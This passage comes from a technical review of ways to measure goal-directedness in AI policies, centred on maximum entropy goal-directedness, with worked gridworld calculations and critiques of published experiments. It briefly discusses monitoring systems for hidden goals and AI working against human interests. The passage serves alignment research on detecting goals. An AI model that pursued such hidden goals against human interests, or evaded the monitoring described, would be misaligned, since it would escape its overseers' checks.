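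Xu had posted an earlier version of the experiment, with more encouraging results. There the scores matched intuition, and scrambled policies rated lower than intact ones. The set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Earlier version | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Where sparse rewards could appear | Only in states that end the episode | In a random 1% of all states |
| Training of each sampled policy | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
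| Rating of normal Taxi policies | Sparse, but falling after about 10,000 episodes | Dense, however long the training |
| Rating of scrambled policies | Lower than intact policies | About the same |

The placement of the rewards probably matters. A reward that ends the episode resembles Taxi's own reward for a delivery, so the earlier classifiers were trained on sparse policies that behaved more like real Taxi policies. But the number of episodes and the training data also changed, so we can't tell from the two experiments which difference was responsible.

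The earlier classifiers' ratings of Taxi agents began to fall as the agents trained beyond 10,000 episodes, even though nothing suggests that the agents were losing their goal. Xu worried that scoring a model might then take about as much computation as training it, because the comparison policies would need equally long training. In the later paper, the ratings no longer depended on the length of training, which Xu and Rivera present as a good sign for measuring goal-directedness with little computation. But the later classifier gave nearly every Taxi policy the same answer, even after scrambling, so its ratings would be stable for any length of training.

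Xu and Rivera call these generalisation tests inconclusive and report them in an appendix. They also point out that such a classifier is hard to check at all. Assuming that well-trained policies are goal-directed would take for granted the claim the measure is supposed to test.

### Continuous states and a language model

The earlier version also included an attempt on neural network policies in CartPole, a game in which the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The state consists of continuous quantities such as the cart's position and the pole's angle, so an agent practically never returns to exactly the same state. If every state has its own random reward, the agent gets a fresh random number at each step and has nothing to learn. Rewarding only the states that end an episode gave the same result, because those states don't repeat either. The sparse and dense samplers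 therefore became indistinguishable.

Dividing the continuous range into cells would give the agent states it could revisit, but Xu did not try this. Xu and Rivera warn that the calculation can require too much computation. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of quantities. Dividing each of CartPole's four quantities into ten intervals makes 10,000 cells, and doing the same for eight quantities would make 100 million.

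For the language model LLaMA-2-7B, Xu and Rivera replaced reward functions with training losses. The dense loss covered every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the sparse loss covered one or ten tokens chosen at random. They trained a classifier on the internal activations of models that had been trained on one set of mathematics problems, then tested it on models trained on another. It ranked the one-token models as sparsest, then the ten-token models, then the dense ones. It also labelled models trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that uses comparisons between whole answers, as sparse with about 66% accuracy.

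The classifier did generalise between datasets, but it's doubtful that the difference it detected is related to goals. The expected loss on a randomly chosen token equals the average loss on all tokens, so both kinds of training push the model towards the same objective, with more noise in the sparse case. Xu and Rivera concede that their classifiers may be detecting artifacts of the fine-tuning process, and that they haven't tested other kinds of model.

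### Charging for the length of the goal

A related definition replaces sparsity with description length. Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, proposes a measure of how many of the bits in a policy's description contribute to its pursuit of a goal. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. For a policy π, a utility function U and a set of prior beliefs M:

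g(π) = the largest value, over all U and M, of [K(π′) − K(U, M)]

Here π′ is the simplest policy that does at least as well as π at achieving U, judged by the beliefs M. A policy scores high if a short goal explains it and no short policy could achieve that goal as well. For example, if U and M together take 500 bits to describe, and every policy at least as successful as π takes 10,000 bits or more, the score is at least 9,500.

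Contrived goals again don't raise the score, because their descriptions are about as long as those of the policies they copy. Very simple behaviour can't score high either, because g is at most the length of the policy's description plus a constant. A rock whose policy is "never move" therefore scores close to zero, even when it is blocking a pipe. By contrast, Orseau and colleagues' mixtures give the rock a low score only if the prior on devices favours the "never move" rule.

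A commenter on Kosoy's article pointed out that the limit also applies to some very strong agents, because a program that searches through all possible plans can be short. Suppose the search procedure takes 1,000 bits, the goal 500, and an instruction to search for an astronomically long time another 50. This agent's score can't go much above 1,550, while the agent in the previous example may play far worse and still score 9,500. Kosoy agreed that the point was important and expects the present version to be only a toy model. A more realistic one would also count computing time, so that a short program with a very long running time would no longer count as simple.

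No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and the formula also requires searching over all utility functions, beliefs and rival policies. Xu and Rivera's sparsity is a crude replacement for this kind of simplicity, but they could use it in an experiment with 500 states.

### Distance from policies trained for a goal

Each of these measures gives a lower score to an agent that is bad at what it is trying to do. Adam Shimi (2020), in *Toying With Goal-Directedness*, objects that AlphaGo would lose consistently to AlphaZero, its stronger successor, but is no less directed at winning. Shimi's alternative, called focus, starts with a goal, defined as a set of states, and a reward function that gives 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. The reference set contains every policy that reinforcement learning produces for this reward, including half-trained ones. The closer a policy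 is to the nearest member of this set, the greater its focus on the goal. For deterministic policies, the distance can be the number of states in which two policies choose different actions.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates effort from ability differently, by estimating ability first. That estimate can be wrong, and a score above 1 would mean that the researchers had misjudged the model's capabilities. Focus needs no such estimate, but it needs a rule about which half-trained policies count. Training can start from any policy and stop at once, so without a minimum amount of training, every policy would be in the reference set and have maximum focus. Shimi suggested requiring at least one update for each state, but gave up the idea after Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, offered a counterexample. In it, someone who wants sweet things tries an unfamiliar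 fruit and finds it bitter. A policy that had already learned about every state would have avoided the fruit, so the person would score lower on focus for not knowing something they couldn't have known.

Broad goals are also a problem, because every policy is optimal for the goal "be in any state" and so has maximum focus on it. Shimi would therefore weight focus in inverse proportion to the number of states in the goal. Joe Collman raised the related case of a system that only fetches bananas, which would also have maximum focus on "fetch bananas or win at chess". Collman proposed testing the policy across many environments, including one with no bananas but with a chess position where it could checkmate in one move.

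Arghal and colleagues compared their language model with optimal policies. The share of its moves that were optimal fell linearly with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps, and its divergence from the optimal policy rose accordingly. Adding half-trained policies to the reference set would reduce the penalty for some of these mistakes, but it would require training on every candidate goal.

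Michele Campolo objects to Shimi's use of distance to measure focus. Suppose an agent is in a chain of 1,000 states, where one action moves it a step forward and the other returns it to the start. One agent gets its reward in state 50, so it walks there, returns to the start and repeats. Another gets its reward in state 51, so it takes one more step before returning. Their policies differ only in state 50, or 0.1% of the table, so by this measure each agent has almost perfect focus on the other's goal. The difference shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer.

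Shimi replied that behaviour perhaps can't distinguish these two goals, but the returns do, at least in one direction. The agent whose goal is state 51 passes through state 50 on every trip and collects 98% of the reward that the other agent would get there. The agent whose goal is state 50 always turns back before state 51, so it would earn nothing if the goal were state 51, even though it chooses the right action for that goal in 999 of 1,000 states.

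## Maximum entropy goal-directedness: definition and algorithm

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) also depends on returns rather than on the number of states in which two policies agree. The corridor calculation was the simplest case of MEG, with a single decision. MacDermott and colleagues presented the measure at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024 and define it for any number of decisions.

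### The most random policy at each level of success

A forecast of perfect play would score minus infinity as soon as the mouse took a wrong turn. MacDermott and colleagues therefore make one forecast for every expected utility that some policy can attain. The forecast for a given level is the policy with the highest entropy among all those that reach exactly that level. For a utility function U and an observed policy π, the score is:

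MEG_U(π) = the largest value, over all these forecasts m, of E_π[ sum over decisions of (log m(action | situation) − log(1 ÷ number of actions)) ]

The average E_π runs over episodes that the observed policy generates.

In the corridor, where the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse that goes to it 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Other policies also reach 0.6, such as going to the cheese every time it is on the left but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. That policy has an average entropy of 0.34 nats, while going to the cheese 80% of the time on both sides has an entropy of 0.50 nats, the highest possible for an expected utility of 0.6.

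The soft-optimal rule gives the same policy when e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, so e^(2β) = 4 and β = log 2. This value of β produces the forecast that scored 0.19 nats higher than a coin flip. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best β is infinite, the forecast scores 0 and MEG is 0.69 nats.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) show in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* that the most random policy has the best worst-case log score of any forecast built on the same information, which is a practical reason to use it. Suppose we know only that a mouse finds the cheese 80% of the time. If we forecast 100% on the left and 60% on the right, but the true rates are 60% on the left and 100% on the right, our score is minus infinity. A forecast of 80% on both sides scores −0.50 in either case.

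The entropy here is causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty of each action given what the system has seen so far and leaves out the randomness of the environment. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. For example, the forecast would make a walk along a windy ledge more likely simply because the wind could push the walker in unpredictable directions.

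### The debt to inverse reinforcement learning, and the problem of scale

MacDermott and colleagues adapted this method from maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced. In maximum causal entropy IRL, a researcher chooses some features of an episode, such as the number of steps and the amount of cheese eaten, and measures their averages in the observed behaviour. The algorithm then finds the most random policy that matches all the averages. This policy is soft-optimal for a weighted sum of the features, and the researcher interprets the weights as a reward function.

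The method tolerates mistakes, which matters for trained policies. Ziebart and colleagues tested it on five simulated helicopter flights of 100 time steps each, which they made by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller. An older method, which looks for a cost function that makes the demonstrations optimal, performed poorly because no such function existed for these noisy flights. The maximum entropy model matches the average performance of the demonstrations by design, even when they are flawed.

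MEG takes the utility function as given and uses a single constraint, on expected utility, whereas IRL uses one constraint per feature and returns a utility function. Someone could instead put a chosen utility function straight into the IRL formula, with β fixed at 1. Researchers often do this with nonlinear utility functions, but the score then depends on the units. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the forecast scores −0.13 when the cheese is worth 1 and −0.018 when it is worth 2, so the same mouse looks more goal-directed after a change of scale. For the 80% mouse, doubling the utility lowers the score from −0.53 to −0.82.

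MEG avoids this because, for any nonzero a, a policy has expected utility u under U exactly when it has expected utility a × u + b under a × U + b. The most random policy at each level is therefore the same for both utility functions. In the algorithm, doubling the utility halves the best β, so the forecast doesn't change.

### Limits on the score, and what ties do to it

MEG is never negative, because the uniformly random policy is always one of the forecasts and scores zero by definition. It is always included because it is the most random policy overall, and therefore the most random at its own level of success. MEG also can't exceed the log of the number of actions, summed over all decisions, because no log-probability can exceed 0. A policy reaches this limit if it is the only optimal policy for the utility function.

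When several policies are optimal, each scores less. If the mouse in the nine-square grid makes exactly four moves, it can follow 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 sequences, six of which reach the cheese. The upper limit for MEG is log 256 = 5.55 nats. The most random optimal policy takes each of the six routes with probability 1/6, so a mouse that always goes up, up, right, right scores log 256 − log 6 = 3.75.

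At each square, this forecast weights tied moves by the number of shortest routes they leave, so it doesn't always split ties evenly. After a first move up, a second move up leaves one shortest route and a move right leaves two, so their probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. MacDermott and colleagues describe the policy at this extreme as choosing uniformly among the best actions. That is correct for a single decision, but here it would give an entropy of 1.73 nats, slightly less than the 1.79 nats of six equally likely routes.

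MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Since e^3.75 is about 43, each successful run is 43 times as probable under the goal-based forecast as under random movement. A longer task provides more chances to collect this evidence and has a higher maximum score, so a score of 3.75 in one environment isn't directly comparable to 3.75 in another.

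### Pursuing a goal and avoiding it

The multiplier a in the rescaling result can be negative, so every policy has the same MEG for U as for −U. In the corridor, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for getting it, the same as a mouse that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues consider this reasonable because they want to measure how unlikely a policy's performance on a utility function is to be accidental, and consistent failure in a two-way choice is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success. Giving a high score to a policy that reliably minimises something valuable is also useful for anyone worried about AI systems that work against human interests.

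Despite the symmetry, success and failure do not score equally in every environment. In the four-move grid, 250 of the 256 sequences miss the cheese, so a mouse that never reaches it scores only log(256 ÷ 250) = 0.02 nats.

MacDermott and colleagues also mention a signed version, whose score is negative when a policy does worse than random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* uses a signed measure and calls the negative range "anti-goal-directedness".

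### Utilities that no action can change

If the system's actions don't affect the utility, every policy has the same expected utility, so the only forecast is the uniform one and MEG is zero. The same is true of a constant utility function, for which every policy is optimal. Definitions based on optimality need an extra rule for this case. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out that any variable in their causal models counts as an agent with a constant utility function, so they separately define a non-trivial agent, whose behaviour must differ between at least two settings of its environment.

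Rajcic and Søgaard are not satisfied with a MEG of 0 for a mouse in a grid without cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. They accept that MEG is 0 here, but note that 0 is the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say that the result "maybe" covers this case, depending on how we formalise it.

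The result does cover the black hole if both directions lead to the same utility. Its formal statement requires that no causal path run from the decisions to the utility, but the proof uses only the fact that all policies have equal expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard's first point is harder to dismiss. A mouse that badly wants cheese it can't reach and a mouse that doesn't care about cheese both score 0, so a score of 0 is no evidence about whether the mouse wants the cheese.

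They also imagine replacing the mouse with a stone, which can't move. Its MEG depends on the list of possible actions. If the list contains only "stay still", there is nothing to predict and MEG is 0. If an observer assumes the stone has four possible moves, as with the rock in the pipe, staying still may be the only optimal policy for keeping the water back, in which case MEG reaches its maximum of log 4 = 1.39 nats per step.

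### When a means looks like an end

So far the observer has considered a single utility function. MacDermott and colleagues also define MEG for a set of variables, as the largest MEG for any utility function of those variables. In the corridor, the obvious variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese. Because scale doesn't matter, there are only three utility functions to try: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and being indifferent. For the 80% mouse, these give 0.19, 0.19 and 0, so the MEG for this variable is 0.19.

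Suppose the mouse's choices affect some later outcome T only through an intermediate outcome S, so that once we know S, knowing the choices doesn't help us predict T any further. Their theorem on pseudo-terminal goals establishes that the mouse's MEG for S is then at least as high as its MEG for T.

For example, suppose a mouse that gets the cheese has a 90% chance of surviving the winter and a mouse that misses it has a 50% chance. If survival is worth +1 and death −1, getting the cheese has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and missing it has an expected utility of 0. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility whether we score survival directly or give 0.8 for cheese and 0 for no cheese. The two utility functions lead to the same forecasts, and the mouse scores 0.19 for both. The general proof converts any utility function of T into one of S by averaging T's utility over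 what follows from each value of S. Every goal about T thus has an equivalent goal about S, but other goals about S may fit the behaviour better.

An observer doesn't have to follow the consequences of a policy far into the future. MacDermott and colleagues write that an agent with goals about next week must also appear goal-directed about tomorrow. This holds only if "tomorrow" includes everything through which the agent can affect next week. If chasing the cheese also tired the mouse and made it less likely to survive, measuring goal-directedness toward the cheese alone wouldn't be enough. The theorem also means that a high score for S doesn't show whether the system wants S for its own sake or as a means to T.

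### Computing the score for a known utility function

In an MDP, the most random policy at each level of success is unique, and apart from the limiting cases it is a soft-optimal policy for some β. MacDermott and colleagues can therefore search over the single number β instead of over policies. For each β, they use soft value iteration to compute the value of every action in every state, including its effects on later steps.

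The procedure works backwards. At the last step, the soft value Q of an action is its expected reward. At every earlier step it is:

Q(state, action) = expected reward + expected value of [(1/β) × log(sum over next actions of exp(β × Q(next state, next action)))]

Ordinary planning would put the value of the best next action inside the square brackets. The log of the sum of exponentials is a softened version of that maximum. If the next two actions are worth 1 and 0, it equals 1.31 at β = 1 and almost exactly 1 at β = 10. The excess over 1 is a bonus for allowing random choice. Once the procedure reaches the first step, the policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q).

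In the four-move grid, β = 0.51 gives a soft-optimal mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time. On its first move, it goes up or right with probability 45% each and bumps into each of the two walls with probability 5%. When it is next to the cheese on its last move, it makes the correct move 98% of the time. Any wrong move prevents the mouse from reaching the cheese, but a mouse that fails early can move at random for the rest of the episode. Early failures therefore add more entropy for the same loss of utility, so the maximum entropy policy fails early more often than late.

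The algorithm finds the best β using the slope of the predictive score with respect to β, which equals the observed policy's expected return minus the soft-optimal policy's. If the observed policy has the higher return, the return predicted at the current β is too low, so β must increase. In each round, the algorithm runs soft value iteration, calculates the soft-optimal policy's return, and adjusts β in proportion to the difference between the two returns.

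For the 80% mouse in the corridor, whose return is 0.6, the rounds look like this when β changes by exactly the size of the gap:

| Round | β | Return of the soft-optimal mouse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.683 | 0.593 | 0.007 |

The values approach log 2 = 0.693. The score is concave in β, so small enough steps lead to the best value. For an optimal policy, β grows without limit and never reaches a best value, but the score still converges. In the corridor, MEG is within 0.003 nats of its final value at β = 3.

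The observer can do without an explicit causal model of the environment but must be able to run other policies in it, because a record of the system's behaviour doesn't include the soft-optimal policy's return. Each round also involves every state, so large environments take a lot of computation.

Other agents complicate the calculation. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice moving at the same time and competing for one piece of cheese, so each mouse's best move depends on the other's. They argue that accounting for this mutual influence makes the measurement computationally intractable. The problem is smaller for frozen policies, because the second mouse's policy no longer changes and can be built into the transition probabilities that the first mouse faces. Ziebart and colleagues use the same reduction for games in which the other players' policies are known. The resulting score measures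 one mouse's goal-directedness against one particular rival. It would not show whether the two mice were acting together as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues say that none of the prediction-based measures of individual agency formally covers this question.

### Why only the return counts

The observed policy affects the algorithm's adjustments to β and the final score only through the gap between two returns. The derivation below combines definitions from MacDermott and colleagues' paper with a step that Gleave and Toyer use to analyse IRL. MacDermott and colleagues' paper does not include this derivation.

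Write V for the softened maximum of Q in a state. The soft-optimal policy's log-probability for an action is then:

log P(action | state) = β × [Q(state, action) − V(state)]

By the definition of soft value iteration, Q is the expected reward plus the expected V of the next state. Each step of an episode therefore contributes, on average:

β × [reward + V(next state) − V(current state)]

When we add up the steps, each V in the middle of the episode appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. (The V after the last step is zero.) What remains is:

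average log-probability of an episode = β × (expected return of the observed policy) − β × V(start)

The second term is the same for every policy, so two policies with equal returns get equal scores from every soft-optimal forecast. One of the policies with the same return as the observed policy is the best forecast itself, because the algorithm stops when the two returns match. A policy's average log-probability for its own actions is minus its entropy. Hence:

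MEG = highest possible entropy − entropy of the most random policy with the same return

For the 80% mouse, β × return = 0.693 × 0.6 = 0.416, and β × V(start) = log(2 + 0.5) = 0.916. The difference is −0.50, which matches the earlier score, and adding 0.69 gives a MEG of 0.19. The mouse that always finds the cheese on the left and finds it 60% of the time on the right has the same return of 0.6, so its MEG is also 0.19, even though it behaves more predictably.

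The four-move grid covers a wider range. The returns include the loss of 1 point per move.

| How often the mouse gets the cheese | Return | Best β | Entropy of the most random policy | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −4 | −∞ | 5.52 | 0.02 |
| 2.3% (random moves) | −3.77 | 0 | 5.55 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.37 | 4.35 | 1.20 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.51 | 3.04 | 2.51 |
| Always | 6 | ∞ | 1.79 | 3.75 |

MEG is zero at the random policy's return and rises as return moves above or below it. Its slope at any return is the best β, so each further point away from the random policy's return adds more to MEG than the last.

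Known-utility MEG ranks policies that do better than random exactly as their returns do, so a researcher who already has the returns of two such frozen policies on the same task learns nothing new about which is more goal-directed. The formula does convert a return, which may be in points, metres or pieces of cheese, into a measure of how hard that return would be to get by acting randomly. The same return gives a lower MEG when the task is easy, as in some of MacDermott and colleagues' tests in CliffWorld.

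Regular behaviour alone does not raise MEG. A mouse in the corridor that always turns right finds the cheese half the time, so its average return and its MEG for cheese are both 0. Orseau and colleagues' device mixture would soon predict this mouse almost perfectly.

A small change to a policy can also change its score greatly. MacDermott and colleagues warn that this can happen when two almost identical policies act differently in the starting state and so end up in different parts of the environment. In the grid, changing the first move from "up" to "left" makes the mouse bump into the wall for the whole episode and lowers its score from 3.75 to 0.02. On Campolo's chain, the agent that turns back at state 50 would score almost zero for the goal of reaching state 51, though changing one action would make it optimal.

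Estimates of MEG from recorded episodes are biased upward when β is fitted to those same episodes, as it is in this algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues say that averaging over a set of trajectories instead of over the policy gives an unbiased estimate, but that is true only for a forecast fixed in advance. Suppose we watch a mouse that moves at random, with a true MEG of 0, for a single trial. The best β is infinite if the mouse gets the cheese and minus infinity if it misses, and the estimate is 0.69 either way. With ten trials, the estimate is still about 0.05 too high on average, and the error disappears as the number of trials grows. A cautious researcher would fit β on one set of episodes and compute the score on another.

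### Searching for an unknown utility function

An observer of a trained policy often doesn't know which goal to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. Unknown-utility MEG is the largest MEG over a class of utility functions, and it can be much higher than the score for the goal the observer first thought of.

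The mouse that always goes up, up, right, right scores 3.75 for reaching the cheese. If the class of utility functions contains every function of the squares visited, it includes one that gives 10 points for the cheese and 1 point for the top-left corner. Only one sequence of four moves passes through that corner and reaches the cheese, and the mouse always takes it. Its unknown-utility MEG is therefore 5.55, the maximum. The mouse may not care about the corner, but the narrower goal predicts its route better. How much such goals inflate the score depends on which variables the utility functions may use.

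Unknown-utility MEG also depends on the policy only through its expected return under each utility function in the class. If the utilities are functions of state alone, those returns depend only on how often the policy visits each state, so two policies with the same visit frequencies have the same unknown-utility MEG.

To search the class, MacDermott and colleagues let a neural network with parameters θ compute the utility. Each round runs soft value iteration for the current network, then adjusts both β and θ to improve the prediction. The slope with respect to θ is again a difference between two averages:

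β × (average of the utility's gradient under the observed policy − the same average under the soft-optimal policy)

In effect, the update raises the utility of states that the observed policy visits more often than the forecast does, and lowers the utility of states that it visits less often. (The paper leaves out the factor β. This only changes the step size when β is positive, but it would send the search in the wrong direction when β is negative.)

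When the utility function is a neural network, this search may stop at a local maximum of the score instead of the highest one. If the utility were a weighted sum of fixed features, the search would be ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL, and gradient steps would lead to the best weights. The true maximum is at least as high as the score of any utility function the search finds, so the algorithm gives a lower bound on unknown-utility MEG. In environments too large for exact soft value iteration, sampling errors make even the lower bound approximate.

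A low result can thus mean either that no utility function in the class predicts the policy well or that the search missed one that does. Running the search several times from different starting parameters helps somewhat. The training reward provides a firmer check when the network can represent it. The maximum over the class can't be lower than the known-utility score for that reward, so if the search returns less, it has stopped short of the maximum.

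## What maximum entropy scores showed in a gridworld

The search stopped short in this way in one of the two experiments MacDermott and colleagues ran to test their algorithms. Both take place in CliffWorld, a grid 4 squares high and 10 wide. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has to reach the top-right corner. The eight squares between them are a cliff, so the agent has to go round through the rows below. On each move there is a 30% chance that wind carries it one square further up than intended, towards the cliff. The reward for each step is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. Reaching the goal doesn't end the episode, so a good agent gets most of its return by staying there.

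The paper doesn't mention training the policies in these experiments. Its algorithm comes from the open-source library imitation, and one of the library's tutorials, *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, runs it on a CliffWorld seven squares wide. The tutorial computes its expert policy with a planner that works backwards through a known table of transitions. It calls this policy optimal, but imitation's source code uses the softened maximum, so the policy is soft-optimal with β = 1. With rewards this large, the two differ little.

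### Making the goal easier to reach

In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal along the top row and down the right-hand column, to a length of 1, 2, 3 or 4 squares. They scored an optimal policy for each version. The unknown-utility figures are averages over several runs, because the search starts from a random neural network.

| Length of goal region | Known-utility MEG (nats) | Unknown-utility MEG (nats) |
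|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-utility score roughly halves when the goal gets larger. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well on an easier task, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The score also falls for the mouse that makes exactly four moves in the nine-square grid. If only the top-right corner counts as the goal, 6 of the 256 possible move sequences succeed, and a perfect mouse scores 3.75. If the two squares next to the corner also count, 34 sequences succeed and the score falls to 2.02.

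The unknown-utility score stays high because a narrower goal predicts the policy better than the true reward does. An optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares because it can start collecting reward there sooner. Plots of where the agent spends its time show that, with a goal region of length 4, it consistently aims for the same part of the region. A utility function that rewards only that part fits the behaviour just as well as the true reward, and fewer policies do well on it. The measure therefore favours this function, even though the planner was given a reward that is the same for every goal square. The agent appears to prefer one part of the region only because of where it started.

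MacDermott and colleagues write that the known-utility score decreased as the task became easier, but in their table it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 between lengths 3 and 4. This isn't necessarily an error, because a larger goal can also change which policies are optimal. Suppose the nine-square mouse earns a point for every step it spends in a goal square, and the top-left corner becomes a second goal. The best plan is now to go up twice and then bump into the walls of that corner for the last two moves. Only 4 of the 256 sequences do this, so MEG rises from 3.75 to 4.16 even though the goal has doubled in size. In CliffWorld, each extra square on the top row also brings the nearest goal square one column closer, and an optimal agent has to get there promptly. The paper doesn't discuss the rise, so a numerical cause is also possible.

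The unknown-utility score for length 1 is too low, because it is below the known-utility score. A network with one hidden layer of 256 units can fit any list of 40 numbers, one for each square, so it can represent the true reward. The correct unknown-utility score is therefore at least 37.8, the known-utility score, but the search returned 34.3. The spread of 2.6 is also four or five times as large as in the other rows, which suggests that different runs stopped in different places.

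One likely reason is that the search ended too early. By default, imitation stops after 1,000 rounds, or sooner if the predicted number of visits to every square comes within 0.001 of the observed number. In the tutorial, the largest gap was still 0.047 after 750 rounds. MacDermott and colleagues may have used other settings, but the problem is worse for a truly optimal policy because its best β is infinite. An error of at least 3.5 nats is larger than the differences between the other unknown-utility scores, so the rise from 32.1 to 35.4 may not reflect a real increase.

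The class of utility functions also matters. When the tutorial restricted the reward to a weighted sum of the agent's row and column, the best fit produced a policy with an average return of 116. The 256-unit network matched the expert's 325. A researcher who used only the simpler class would have concluded that the expert's behaviour was hard to explain by any goal.

### Adding mistakes

In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues kept the task fixed and made the policy worse. They scored epsilon-greedy policies with ε from 0.1 to 0.9.

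| ε | Known-utility MEG (nats) | Unknown-utility MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy gets closer to random, as they should. The small rise in the known-utility score at 0.9 probably comes from how the experiment generates mistakes. If a mistake always means taking one of the three other actions, the policy is uniformly random at ε = 0.75. At ε = 0.9 it takes the best action only 10% of the time, which is less often than chance, and MEG counts reliable failure as well as success. Near the random policy, MEG grows with the square of the distance from it. Since 0.9 is three times as far from 0.75 as 0.8 is, its score should be about nine times as high, and the ratio in the table is eight. If mistakes could also include the best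 action, the score should have kept falling until ε = 1.

The score at ε = 0.1 is much harder to explain. An agent that takes the best action 90% of the time scores 2.4, which is 94% below the optimal agent's 37.8 in the same environment. An obvious explanation is that mistakes next to a cliff greatly reduce the return. Known-utility MEG depends on the policy only through its return, so a rough calculation can test this.

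If an agent at the goal can move up, down, left or right, moving up or right bumps it into a wall and loses no points. Moving left puts it on the cliff for one step, where it gets −10 instead of +10, a loss of 20 points. Moving down loses 11 points unless the wind carries the agent straight back, so the average loss is 7.7. If left and down each have a probability of 3.3%, the agent loses about 0.92 points per step. The most random policy with that loss has a β of about 0.2. That policy predicts the agent's moves 0.40 nats per step better than a uniform guess, compared with 0.69 for an agent that never leaves the goal.

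So lost return at the goal should lower the score by about 40%, not 94%. The total is also too small. Each move can add at most log 4 = 1.39 nats, so the optimal policy's 37.8 nats required an episode of at least 28 moves. If the agent needs about ten moves to reach the goal, the remaining 18 should add about 7 nats. On the way, the agent loses some return by slipping near the cliff, but it also makes moves that the goal helps to predict. If fewer than two of the four actions kept the agent in the goal, each step there would add more than 0.40 nats.

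The calculation is crude, but it leaves most of the drop unexplained. The search for β may have stopped too early, or the two experiments may have used different settings. The paper doesn't comment on the figure. A 10% error rate probably does lower MEG, but 2.4 is a poor guide to how much.

The gap between the two columns could also mislead someone monitoring a system for hidden goals. The policy here had none, because it was built from the true reward with random mistakes added. Yet at ε = 0.1, where the policy is nearly optimal for that reward, some utility function found by the search scores more than ten times as high as the reward does.

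### Aim, skill and difficulty in one number

The experiments vary the difficulty of the task and the competence of the policy, and both change the score. In the nine-square grid, a perfect mouse scores 2.02 when the goal covers three squares, and so does a mouse that reaches a single-square goal in the corner 70% of the time. An observer therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a mouse is doing an easy task perfectly or a harder one imperfectly.

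Episode length also affects MEG, because each additional step an optimal CliffWorld agent spends in the goal adds to its score. The tutorial's episodes last 40 moves, which would put the maximum at 55.5 nats, but MacDermott and colleagues specify their own episode length only in the code. Dividing a score by its maximum would make long and short episodes easier to compare, but it would not correct for differences in difficulty or skill.

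Rajcic and Søgaard object to this mixture, arguing that a measure should distinguish being optimised towards a goal from being able to reach it. MEG can't do this, because two policies with the same return get the same score even if one lacks the goal and the other lacks the skill.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the score is for. In their interim report *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024) deliberately include competence in goal-directedness, which they define as a model's ability to steer the world towards an outcome. This takes both an intention and the competence to carry it out. In their view, competence matters more for the threats they study, because an agent that can't achieve its goals is less dangerous. Including competence is reasonable for judging how much harm a system could do today, but less useful for predicting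 what it would do after more training, when a clumsy agent with a bad goal may have become skilful.

### Comparing performance with ability

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tries to remove competence from the score with this formula:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) ÷ (best return the system's capabilities allow − random return)

The corridor mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time has a return of 0.6, and a random mouse has a return of 0. If 80% is the best this mouse can do, perhaps because its sense of smell is poor, its score is 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1. If it could find the cheese every time, its score is 0.6 ÷ 1 = 0.6. Its MEG is 0.19 in both cases.

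The best return that the capabilities allow is difficult to estimate. The researchers used Blocksworld, a text environment in which a language model stacks blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, it only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulated a model that measures every block as accurately as the language model did in the separate test and picks the two with the highest estimates.

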